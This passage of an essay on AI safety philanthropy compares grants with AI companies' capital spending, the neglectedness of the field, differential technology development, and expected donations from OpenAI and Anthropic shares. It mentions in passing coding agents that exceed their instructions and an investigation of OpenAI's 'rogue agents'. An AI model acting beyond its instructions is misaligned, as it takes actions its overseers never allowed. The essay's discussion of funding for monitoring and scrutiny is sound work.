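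This model fits only if labs want the method enough to use it, but not so much that they would soon have invented it themselves. A tool that catches coding agents exceeding their instructions might qualify, since it prevents accidents and customers would like it too. But the better the tool is for business, the more likely a lab is already building one, which makes adoption more likely with or without the grant. One commenter on *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* expects most donations from Anthropic's shareholders to pay for the sort of safety research that AI companies already do. A grant would probably achieve more by funding a shared test that every lab would use but no lab wants to pay for.

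Finally, funding may have no effect until it reaches a threshold. A scheme for labs to inspect one another may be nearly worthless with four labs and very valuable with five, if the fifth could otherwise race ahead. New fields have thresholds too. The post *A cause can be too neglected* discusses helping animals that almost nobody works on, such as baitfish. It points out that the first funder must pay to build basic knowledge and start an organisation where every employee is a beginner. AI safety as a whole got past this stage years ago, but software for better reasoning, which gets around $1 million a year in clearly labelled grants, may not have.

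The model is less bleak when donors don't know where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between $1.85 billion and $11.85 billion, an extra $100 million has a 1% chance of crossing it, so donors should treat the expected benefit as rising steadily with funding across that range.

The four models can all be right about different grants. If a funder pays for an advert, a theorem, a monitoring tool and an inspection scheme, each grant fits a different model, so there is no reason to expect one ratio to describe all four.

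### The argument from neglectedness

Many small funders rely on a different argument, that a dollar does more good where few other dollars go. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the best-known version. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, multiplies three factors:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

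Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Solvability is how much of the problem would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is how large an extra dollar is relative to current spending. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million, but only 0.1% for one that spends $1 billion.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. People take the best opportunities first, so each extra dollar does less good as more money arrives.
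2. Returns are roughly logarithmic. If two problems have the same scale and solvability, and one gets a tenth of the money, an extra dollar does ten times as much good there.
3. Other people have neglected this problem for bad reasons, for example because they don't care about those it would help.
4. People spend little on this problem.
5. So an extra dollar does an unusual amount of good here.

None of these premises involves commercial spending. If the hyperscalers halved their capex, AI safety would be just as neglected as it is today. The 1-to-400 ratio therefore isn't evidence of neglectedness, although people often use it that way. Capex can matter only through the other factors. For example, more computing might make AI more dangerous, which would increase the scale of the problem.

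Premise 4 has become much weaker for AI safety. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where every two points represent a tenfold difference in spending, so a field with $1 million in annual spending scores 10 and one with $1 billion scores 4. AI safety scored about 8 in 2017, when it received around $9 million, and scores about 3.5 now. On this factor alone, an extra dollar is worth about 200 times less than it was then. AI safety may still be an excellent use of money, because AI looks much more important than it did in 2017, but the argument now depends more on scale.

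Tools for better reasoning score far higher, at about 10, if only the $0.6–1.3 million of clearly labelled grants is counted. On that count, the category is more than a thousand times as neglected as AI safety. But the score falls to 5.5 on the broadest count of such grants, about $185 million. 80,000 Hours itself warns that people can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

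Companies' existing work on such tools also matters. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the money people deliberately spend on a problem, then gives the problem a lower solvability score if businesses have been working on related things. Someone who wants to fund an AI writing assistant may find almost no charitable money in the area, but may also find that commercial firms have tried most of the obvious ideas.

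#### Perhaps others know something

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. A field may have little money because people who looked at it found nothing worth funding. The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* starts from an extreme case in which every donor is well informed and has the same values. Donors would keep moving money to wherever the next dollar did the most good, until every funded cause was equally good at the margin, however much money it had. Unfunded causes would be worse, so the most neglected causes would be the ones to avoid.

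The post then models a cause's impact as (p + u) × ln(r), where r is the money already in it, p is how important and tractable it looks to the donor, and u is whatever the donor can't see. The value of the next dollar is therefore (p + u)/r. Suppose one cause has $10 million, another has $100 million, and p is 1 for both. If u is zero for both, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller cause. But if the larger cause has more money because other funders know that its u is 9, the next dollar does equal good in either, though a donor who looked only at p and r would still think the smaller cause was ten times better.

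Donors can look for causes that others ignore for reasons unrelated to how much good the money would do, rather than prefer whatever has the least money. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about a thing ten times as much as other people do should expect about ten times the impact, by their own standards, from working on it. It gives future generations as an example of something society undervalues.

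This reply is more convincing about hyperscalers than about other AI safety funders. Hyperscalers buy servers to make money, so the fact that they don't fund safety research is very little evidence about whether the research is any good. Other AI safety funders share most of a small funder's values and have read many of the same papers, yet they have still given very little to reasoning tools. They may know that the tools rarely catch on, or they may just be busy. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, so a small project could go unfunded there simply because nobody had time to evaluate it. A donor could easily ask some of these funders why they passed, and would learn more from their answers than from the size of the field.

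John Halstead, a critic of the framework, goes further and treats neglectedness as just one determinant of a problem's tractability. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* replies that all three factors are needed when returns diminish. The dispute is partly about how to define the factors. Since 2017, 80,000 Hours has defined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve, so anything other funders know about tractability belongs in that number. The formula gives the right answer if donors include that information, but they make a mistake if they give every problem roughly the same solvability and let neglectedness determine their priorities.

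#### Perhaps returns don't diminish

Premises 1 and 2 can fail as well. In a competitive market, a firm whose unit costs fall as it grows will usually keep growing until they stop falling. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* suggests that the same is true of some charities but not others. The Against Malaria Foundation has many strategic donors, who would probably give more if it became more cost-effective. Donors to other causes may not notice or respond to such improvements, so some charities could be stuck at a size where extra money would make them more efficient.

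Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, adds that curves of diminishing returns have different scales and shapes, so a billion dollars might fund all the good opportunities in one field but only a small fraction of them in another. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that joining a popular movement can speed up a change that is already happening, so supporting a crowded cause may still be worthwhile.

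80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at a very small scale, and more commonly inside a single organisation, but thinks diminishing returns are normal for whole problems. It also thinks that trying something new has the extra benefit of showing whether it works. The possibility of increasing returns therefore isn't much of a reason to give up on neglected fields. For a small funder, it probably means giving one promising group enough to operate properly before spreading money across ten.

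#### Perhaps companies undo the work

Being outspent doesn't reduce what a grant achieves, except in a contest. Suppose donors pay for a year of safety research, and companies spend another $730 billion that year making AI more powerful. If the companies would have spent the money anyway, the research still makes the world safer than it would otherwise have been.

The worry is serious when companies respond to the grant. A lab might cut its own safety budget because outsiders are doing the work. If it cuts 40 cents for every dollar donors spend, each dollar buys only 60 cents of extra safety research. Or the research might make a product safe enough to sell, so the lab releases it sooner and earns more money to build the next one. The grant's effect could then be negative.

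Donors can reduce this risk by funding work that no lab would have paid for, such as independent investigations of labs' accidents. They can also favour results that last, such as mathematical proofs, which remain valid even after a company doubles its data centres. A safety test designed for last year's models may be useless. If new models make old safety work obsolete as fast as researchers can produce it, AI safety is closer to a contest, and c matters again.

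### Changing the order of inventions

A small funder that can make protective technologies arrive earlier might not need to slow companies down or match their spending. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an early form of this idea, called differential technology development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, describes it as changing the relative timing of inventions to reduce a particular risk. Both governments and philanthropic funders of research can do this.

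Three kinds of invention can help. Safety technologies make a dangerous thing less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect people from a danger without changing its source, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk, as solar panels do.

Anders Sandberg gives most of the argument's premises in *Differential Technology Development*. One is Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. Sandberg's history of bans gives this some support. No ban has worked completely, but bans have tended to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide, and to fail when a technology is easy to copy and many people want it badly. AI fits both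 descriptions in part, since data centres are among the largest and most visible facilities ever built, but a finished model is a file and almost everybody wants one.

If a dangerous technology is coming sooner or later, the technologies that come before it matter a great deal. Sandberg notes that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages. If they had, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

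The remaining premises are that people can tell which inventions will reduce risk and can speed them up. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Solar power is the best example. The price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled, so early support made panels cheaper, which increased sales and lowered the price further. Sandberg expects extra money to make the most difference in understudied fields, where people learn the most from the first investigations.

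Suppose a dangerous kind of agent will arrive in January 2029 and a reliable way to monitor it will arrive in January 2030, leaving the world exposed for 12 months. A grant that brings the monitoring forward by six months cuts the exposure to six months. If companies then buy more chips and the agent also arrives six months early, the exposure goes back up to 12 months, but it would have been 18 without the grant.

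Sandberg also argues that when any one person can take a harmful action, having many independent actors is dangerous, because one of them will probably misjudge it and go ahead. The same logic should encourage small funders, because a helpful project needs only one funder to recognize its value. If nine funders wrongly reject a protective technology and the tenth pays for it, the world still gets the technology. The tenth funder needs only enough money to complete it, not a large share of total spending.

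Among AI tools, a program that helps a lawyer check contracts could be a substitute for an agent that signs them unsupervised. A forecasting site is harder to classify because it is partly an institution. In their summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues see some merit in a broader definition that would include methods and institutional design.

The main difficulty is telling good inventions from bad ones in advance. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors let a physicist publish work on radar reflections because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers used it to build stealth aircraft. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes the worst case, in which nobody knows how dangerous a technology is until someone invents it.

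Sandberg replies that people often do know, at least roughly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one. Inventions that act directly on a known danger, or that improve in small steps, are easier to judge. But Sandberg also says that general-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge, and AI is about as general as a technology gets. A model that helps voters check a politician's claims can also help the politician lie more convincingly. For this strategy, a test for one known danger or a lock on one dangerous capability is therefore safer than a tool that makes everybody cleverer.

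Work that speeds up protection can also bring the danger forward. Better monitoring makes companies more willing to use agents, and if that brings the agent in the example forward by six months, the exposure is 12 months with or without the grant. The same problem arises when labs respond to safety research, and it has no general solution. Funders have to ask, for each project, whether companies are waiting for it.

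Sandberg expects the strategy to fail in zero-sum situations, where somebody has a reason to oppose each gain. It works best where nobody objects, so it is probably a better guide to funding a dull but useful security tool than to fighting over AI laws. Getting in first may also be less urgent than the timeline suggests. An earlier draft of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread.

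### A bar that almost any grant can clear

The size of the hyperscalers' spending, $730 billion a year, is another argument for small grants. A $10 million grant equals about 0.0014% of that total, or roughly seven minutes of spending. If the grant redirects that much of their money to something better, it has moved as much money as it cost. A 1% chance of redirecting $1 billion, or 0.14% of the total, would move the same amount on average.

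Almost anyone can tell a plausible story in which a clever prototype has a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing 0.14% of what four companies do. Bad proposals meet that threshold about as easily as good ones, so it doesn't help a funder choose between them. The threshold also falls whenever the companies spend more. If they spent $1 trillion, the same grant would need to redirect only 0.001% of it, even though the grant would be no better.

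A redirected dollar is also usually worth less than a donated one, because the company was already getting something for its money and will spend the redirected dollar with its own interests in mind. If redirecting a dollar does a tenth as much good as giving one, the bar rises to 0.014%. Most capex also isn't open to this kind of influence. A reasoning tool won't change what Amazon spends on warehouses, for example. The same $10 million is 0.008% of the frontier labs' research spending and about 1% of what Anthropic seems to spend on computing for safety. Persuading a lab to increase its safety computing by 1% sounds like an achievement, and a funder could reasonably ask an applicant how they would do it.

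Nobody could check whether a grant had met the original threshold. Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its forecast in October was 500 times the $10 million effect that would have to be detected. Even if total capex varied by only 1% from year to year for unrelated reasons, $10 million would be about 1/700 of the normal variation. By a standard rule of thumb for experiments, detecting an effect that small would take more than eight million years of data with the grant and as many without it.

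Smaller claims are easier to test. GiveWell has looked at bed net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but didn't fund, and found that other funders paid for some of them. An AI funder could do the same with applicants it narrowly turned down. If 60% of them raised the money elsewhere within a year, 60% is a decent first guess for the share of its successful applicants who would have raised the money without it. For a tool that a lab has adopted, the funder could ask the lab's engineers when they started using it and whether they were already building their own. The engineers might be too polite to answer frankly, but the funder could check their answers against the dates in their code.

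## How much more money is coming, and whether it can be used

Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic could turn into far more charitable money than AI safety has ever had. That may soon make it much more likely that someone else would have funded a given project. But most of this money is still on paper, and the people who will control it have decided very little about how to spend it.

### From a share price to a grant

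Suppose an employee of an AI company holds shares worth $10 million at the latest price and has pledged half of them to charity. The employee can't sell or donate the shares until the company lists on the stock market and a waiting period, called a lockup, ends. By then the price has fallen 20%, so the pledge is worth $4 million. The shares go into a charitable account that pays out 20% a year, or $800,000 in the first year. If a quarter of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $200,000 that year, or 2% of the original $10 million.

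Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three routes by which those shares could become grants. OpenAI's listing has slipped to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). The table uses Anthropic's November 23 closing price of $87.64 and values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, the valuation in its latest fundraising according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

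| Source | Value ($ billion) | When most of it could move |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | 325 | No date; the listing would make selling easier |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 118 | By November 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 74 | No timetable yet |
| Anthropic employees' pledges, with the company's match | 70 | Spring 2027 |
| **Total** | **587** | |

The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The pledges' reported value has also changed with the share price. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price in October. At the listing price a month later, the same pledge was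 worth $112 billion.

The money in the Public Benefit Fund is more certain because Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into it. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it still decides when to give the money away. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline.

Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion at $95 each. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. But many can't sell or give away most of the rest until spring.

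Much of the employees' money will probably pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Donors take the tax deduction when they put money in and recommend grants whenever they like. Fortune (2026) reported in August that American donor-advised funds held over $300 billion and paid out around a quarter of it each year. That is a much faster rate than at most foundations, but it is an average and could include accounts that give nothing.

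### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

The best-known estimate of the coming money is from May, before either company had set a listing price. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools:

- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders owned roughly 13% of a company worth $900 billion and had pledged 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
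- Anthropic's employees would have about $60 billion in donor-advised funds. This was a cautious update of an older estimate of $20–40 billion, from when the company was worth $350 billion.

The total is $370 billion. If donors spend 10% of it a year, they will give $37 billion annually. If both companies double in value and donors spend 15%, they will give $111 billion a year, which Ransohoff rounds to about $100 billion. Americans give around $600 billion a year to all charities, so even the higher figure would increase that by only about a sixth.

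Using November prices and including the Public Benefit Fund raises the estimate from $37 billion to $59 billion. The 10% used in the estimate is much harder to defend than the asset values.

In Asterisk's July discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said 10% a year was "not a crazy assumption", since these donors may spend faster than others have. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out that rich Americans have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, even after public campaigns to make them give more. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would provide under $6 billion a year for all causes combined.

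Reich's comparison is a little unfair, because it measures giving against everything rich people own, while Ransohoff counts only money they have promised to charity. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5% a year, and at that rate the promised money would produce $18.5 billion a year. Reich also saw a reason for a higher rate, since people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save charitable money for later.

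The largest pool, the OpenAI Foundation, is so far being spent very slowly. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year, about 0.3% of the value of its OpenAI stake at the latest valuation. It is still legally a public charity, but Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. That would be about $16 billion a year, roughly twice what the Gates Foundation spends.

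### Chuzeville's model for AI safety

Most of this money won't go to AI safety. Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026) estimates how much will. Its model starts from similar assets and accounts for when donors can sell, how fast they pay out and which causes they choose. In the base case, the new money available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about level until 2035. Chuzeville describes the model as a scenario rather than a forecast.

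The $6.84 billion comes from two sources, and the one with fewer assets gives more. The founders supply $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of their $78.3 billion in assets. The OpenAI Foundation supplies $3.17 billion a year, or 1.4% of its $221.5 billion. The model leaves employees out of this target.

The date looks reasonable, since the founders' lockup ends by November 2027. If OpenAI lists in June and most holders have a similar six-month wait, its shares will also be easy to sell by the start of 2028.

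The table changes one assumption at a time. The rows for share prices and payouts only scale Chuzeville's result up or down.

| Change to the base case | New money for AI safety ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| Late-November share prices | 10.2 |
| Both companies' values fall by 80% | 1.4 |
| Donors pay out half as fast | 3.4 |
| Founders withdraw their pledges | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI safety giving stays at $250 million | 3.9 |
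| Founders own one percentage point more of Anthropic | 7.2 |

The estimate depends most on share prices, which could easily change it several-fold in either direction. The founders' exact shareholding, though much debated, hardly affects it. Even if share prices fell by 80%, there would still be $1.4 billion a year on top of what existing donors give. That is about three-quarters of what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

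The payout assumption is almost as doubtful, because nobody can check it against market data. The base case requires the OpenAI Foundation to increase its AI safety giving about 13-fold from Manifund's tentative figure of $250 million. It may well do so, but it has published no commitment to give anything close to $3 billion a year.

### Why the field can't spend it all at once

Absorptive capacity is how much money a field can spend in a year without a steep fall in quality. Chuzeville's model puts this at only $0.92 billion in 2028, growing until the field can use the full $6.84 billion in 2033. Over the five years before that, donors would have about $34 billion to give, but would have to hold back about $20 billion of it or spend it on building up the field.

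The model's starting point already looks too low. The main funders expect to give $1.85 billion this year, twice the model's estimate of what the field could use well in 2028. Chuzeville's stricter definition of AI safety probably explains part of the difference, since the model's figure for 2025 is $0.22 billion and Manifund's is $0.57 billion.

The answer depends heavily on how much money the field can already use well. The number of people working on AI safety grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the field can use $1.85 billion well this year and its capacity grows at that rate, it will be able to use $6.84 billion in 2030, three years earlier than in Chuzeville's model. The backlog would be about $5 billion instead of $20 billion. Nobody will know for some time whether funders are spending the $1.85 billion well.

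#### People are the bottleneck

A shortage of people limits spending at several points, starting with grantmaking. At Coefficient's rate this year of roughly $13 million per staff member, giving away $6.84 billion would take more than 500 grantmakers. The field has perhaps a few dozen with much experience judging technical work.

Founders and senior researchers are also scarce, and training more takes years. Suppose a new researcher needs two years of supervision before supervising anyone else, and each senior researcher takes on one person at a time. A field with 100 senior researchers will have 200 after two years and 400 after four. That is 41% growth a year, close to the field's recent rate, and doubling everybody's budget wouldn't speed it up unless the money went to hiring experienced people from elsewhere.

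Coefficient Giving says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Ransohoff worries instead that there are too few good organisations to absorb the money. $50 billion a year could fund 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank with a budget of about $10 million, and far fewer good organisations than that exist.

These claims can be reconciled because Coefficient has plenty of good ideas to fund but too few people to carry them out. More money alone doesn't fix the shortage of people, and if funders bid for the same few researchers, much of it could go to higher pay.

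There is already some sign that philanthropic funding is growing faster than the number of people working in the field. With Coefficient's commitments spread over two years, funding comes to about $380,000 per person in 2025, and about $1 million in 2026 if staff numbers grow by another 40% this year. Such an increase could mean that money is being wasted, or that researchers are finally getting enough computing.

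Computing is the main thing a research group can buy quickly without hiring. Giving about 450 outside researchers as much computing each as researchers at a frontier lab have would cost roughly $3 billion a year, nearly half of Chuzeville's target. Some of them couldn't use nearly that much, because they work on theory or with small models. But the field could spend a lot more on computing before it ran out of sensible experiments, so estimates of how much money it can use are probably too low if they are based only on headcount.

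The shortage is also worse for some causes than for others. Ransohoff thinks that charities that already spend $600 billion a year could take another $50 billion without much trouble. It is less clear whether these donors will like what the charities do. An Anthropic employee who can't find a good AI safety project could buy bed nets instead, which is roughly what Reich recommends.

#### What funders are trying

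Coefficient is trying to build up the field before the money comes. It argues that organisations need time to hire and make plans, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. This is partly why its technical safety and fieldbuilding budget has grown sixfold since 2024. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from this year.

In September Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people who could start ambitious AI safety organisations and then funds them. Coefficient thinks many of the best candidates work at frontier labs. These people don't need the slow training that beginners do, but the labs lose them when they leave. That hardly hurts safety if the new founder was building products, but if they ran the team that tests models before release, the new organisation has to do more for safety than their old work did.

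Faster approval, such as the 12-day decision on Tsimerman's institute, saves grantmakers' time but leads to more mistakes. Suppose a careful process funds 10 projects a year, of which 9 are good, and a quick one funds 20, of which 16 are good. The quick process wastes four grants instead of one but funds seven more good projects. It is much better for a donor with billions waiting, but worse for one with money for only 10 grants.

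Coefficient still expects to turn down many proposals, "even good ones". If other funders become less choosy as their assets grow, Coefficient's standards won't protect the field. Berger expects new donors to follow the advice of organisations like Coefficient well under half the time.

Reich sees more of a future for such organisations. In Reich's experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but they can usually manage only two of the three. One way around this is to give the money to a specialist organisation such as Coefficient. The donor then doesn't need a large staff, but Coefficient has to find the 500 grantmakers.

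### Paying for scrutiny with AI shares

Most of the new money would come from the companies that AI safety groups are meant to check. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares crash, there will be less money for examining AI companies at a time when they need more scrutiny.

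The first half of that argument is clearly right about the new pledges, but the second half depends on why the shares fall. If they fell because of a serious accident, outside investigators would be more useful. If they fell because customers had lost interest in AI, the labs would have less money to build dangerous systems, and there might be less need for scrutiny.

#### The fall in November

On November 5, the Nasdaq index fell by 5.5% and an index of chip companies fell by about 12%, according to *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One cause was fear that the new Congress and local governments would restrict data centres. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi cut the odds that Anthropic would go public this year from nearly 90% to under 60%. Large investors also doubted that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic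 IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*.

Anthropic listed two weeks later anyway, at $83 a share, above its advertised range of $70–78. It was worth about $1.5 trillion after all. The shares closed 17% above the IPO price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it cut these targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion.

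Ordinary share price movements can add or remove far more money than the main AI safety funders give in a year. When Anthropic's shares fell from about $95 to $87.64 in their first few days, the employees' pledges, the matches and the Public Benefit Fund together lost about $12 billion in value, more than those funders would give in six years at this year's rate. OpenAI's lower target reduced the hoped-for value of its foundation's stake by $39 billion.

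But this was a weak test of how grants respond, because very few current grants depend on these shares. Most of Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune, which has some connection to AI but doesn't depend on whether Anthropic can find buyers for its shares.

Slow spending also protects grants from a crash. If OpenAI lost 80% of its value, its foundation's stake would still be worth $65 billion, and giving $1 billion a year would use only 1.5% of it. A donor who gives away 10% every year is much more exposed. At that rate, the founders would give $11.8 billion a year at the November price and $2.4 billion after an 80% fall. If they based each year's giving on the average value over three years, they would still give $8.7 billion in the first year after the fall. Selling the shares early and buying something unrelated to AI would protect their giving better, but the founders mostly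 can't do that until their lockup ends.

#### Conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest are a separate worry from share prices, which would be a problem even if every donor were fair-minded. A donor who holds Anthropic shares gets richer if regulators leave Anthropic alone, and perhaps also if OpenAI does badly, so that donor could be too gentle with Anthropic and too hard on OpenAI. This can happen without any instructions, because a group that hopes to have its grant renewed can guess what its donor would rather not read.

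Readers' trust in safety research depends partly on who funds it, as the investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows. Redwood Research's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI models, worked on the investigation for six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient, so it didn't need OpenAI's money. If Anthropic's founders had funded Redwood instead, a report that found OpenAI careless would have helped their company, and readers would have had good reason to trust the report less.

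Berger answered some of these worries in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that its potential Anthropic donors are individuals rather than a bloc. Somebody also has to pay for outside checks on AI companies. Governments move slowly, their institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and letting companies regulate themselves would be unwise. People who learn the work at nonprofits could later join the regulators.

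This is a convincing case for philanthropy in general, but it is less convincing about where the money comes from, since individuals who own the same shares have the same financial interest. Coefficient would give a better answer by continuing to fund groups that criticise Anthropic after Anthropic's shareholders become some of Coefficient's largest donors.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest because it both owns a large part of OpenAI and controls it. Other nonprofits have questioned its independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). If the foundation paid for an investigation that lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, it would lose $3.25 billion on paper, more than three times what it planned to give away in a year. It might still fund the investigation, and because it controls OpenAI,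 it could act on the findings in ways no other funder could. But few outsiders would want it to be the only funder of such work.

Giving shares away doesn't always reduce a donor's power over a company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company the founders set up, that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters and no right to profits. The founders can therefore donate 80% of their wealth and keep those votes. This is good for charities because it removes one common reason for founders to keep their shares, but it also means the founders would still be running the company whose critics their money might support. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, so the founders' control isn't complete.

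Coefficient already gives away its own shares in AI start-ups, but that doesn't change what its donors own. Refusing AI companies' money, as Astralis does, is a more thorough safeguard, but it would mean giving up a lot of money if most new donors worked at those companies.

Donors can protect a grantmaker's independence by making their gifts final. A donor who gives $500 million at once has no leverage over the grantmaker afterwards, but a donor who gives $50 million a year for ten years can stop after an unwelcome report. Until the founders hand over the shares they have pledged, they can do the same.
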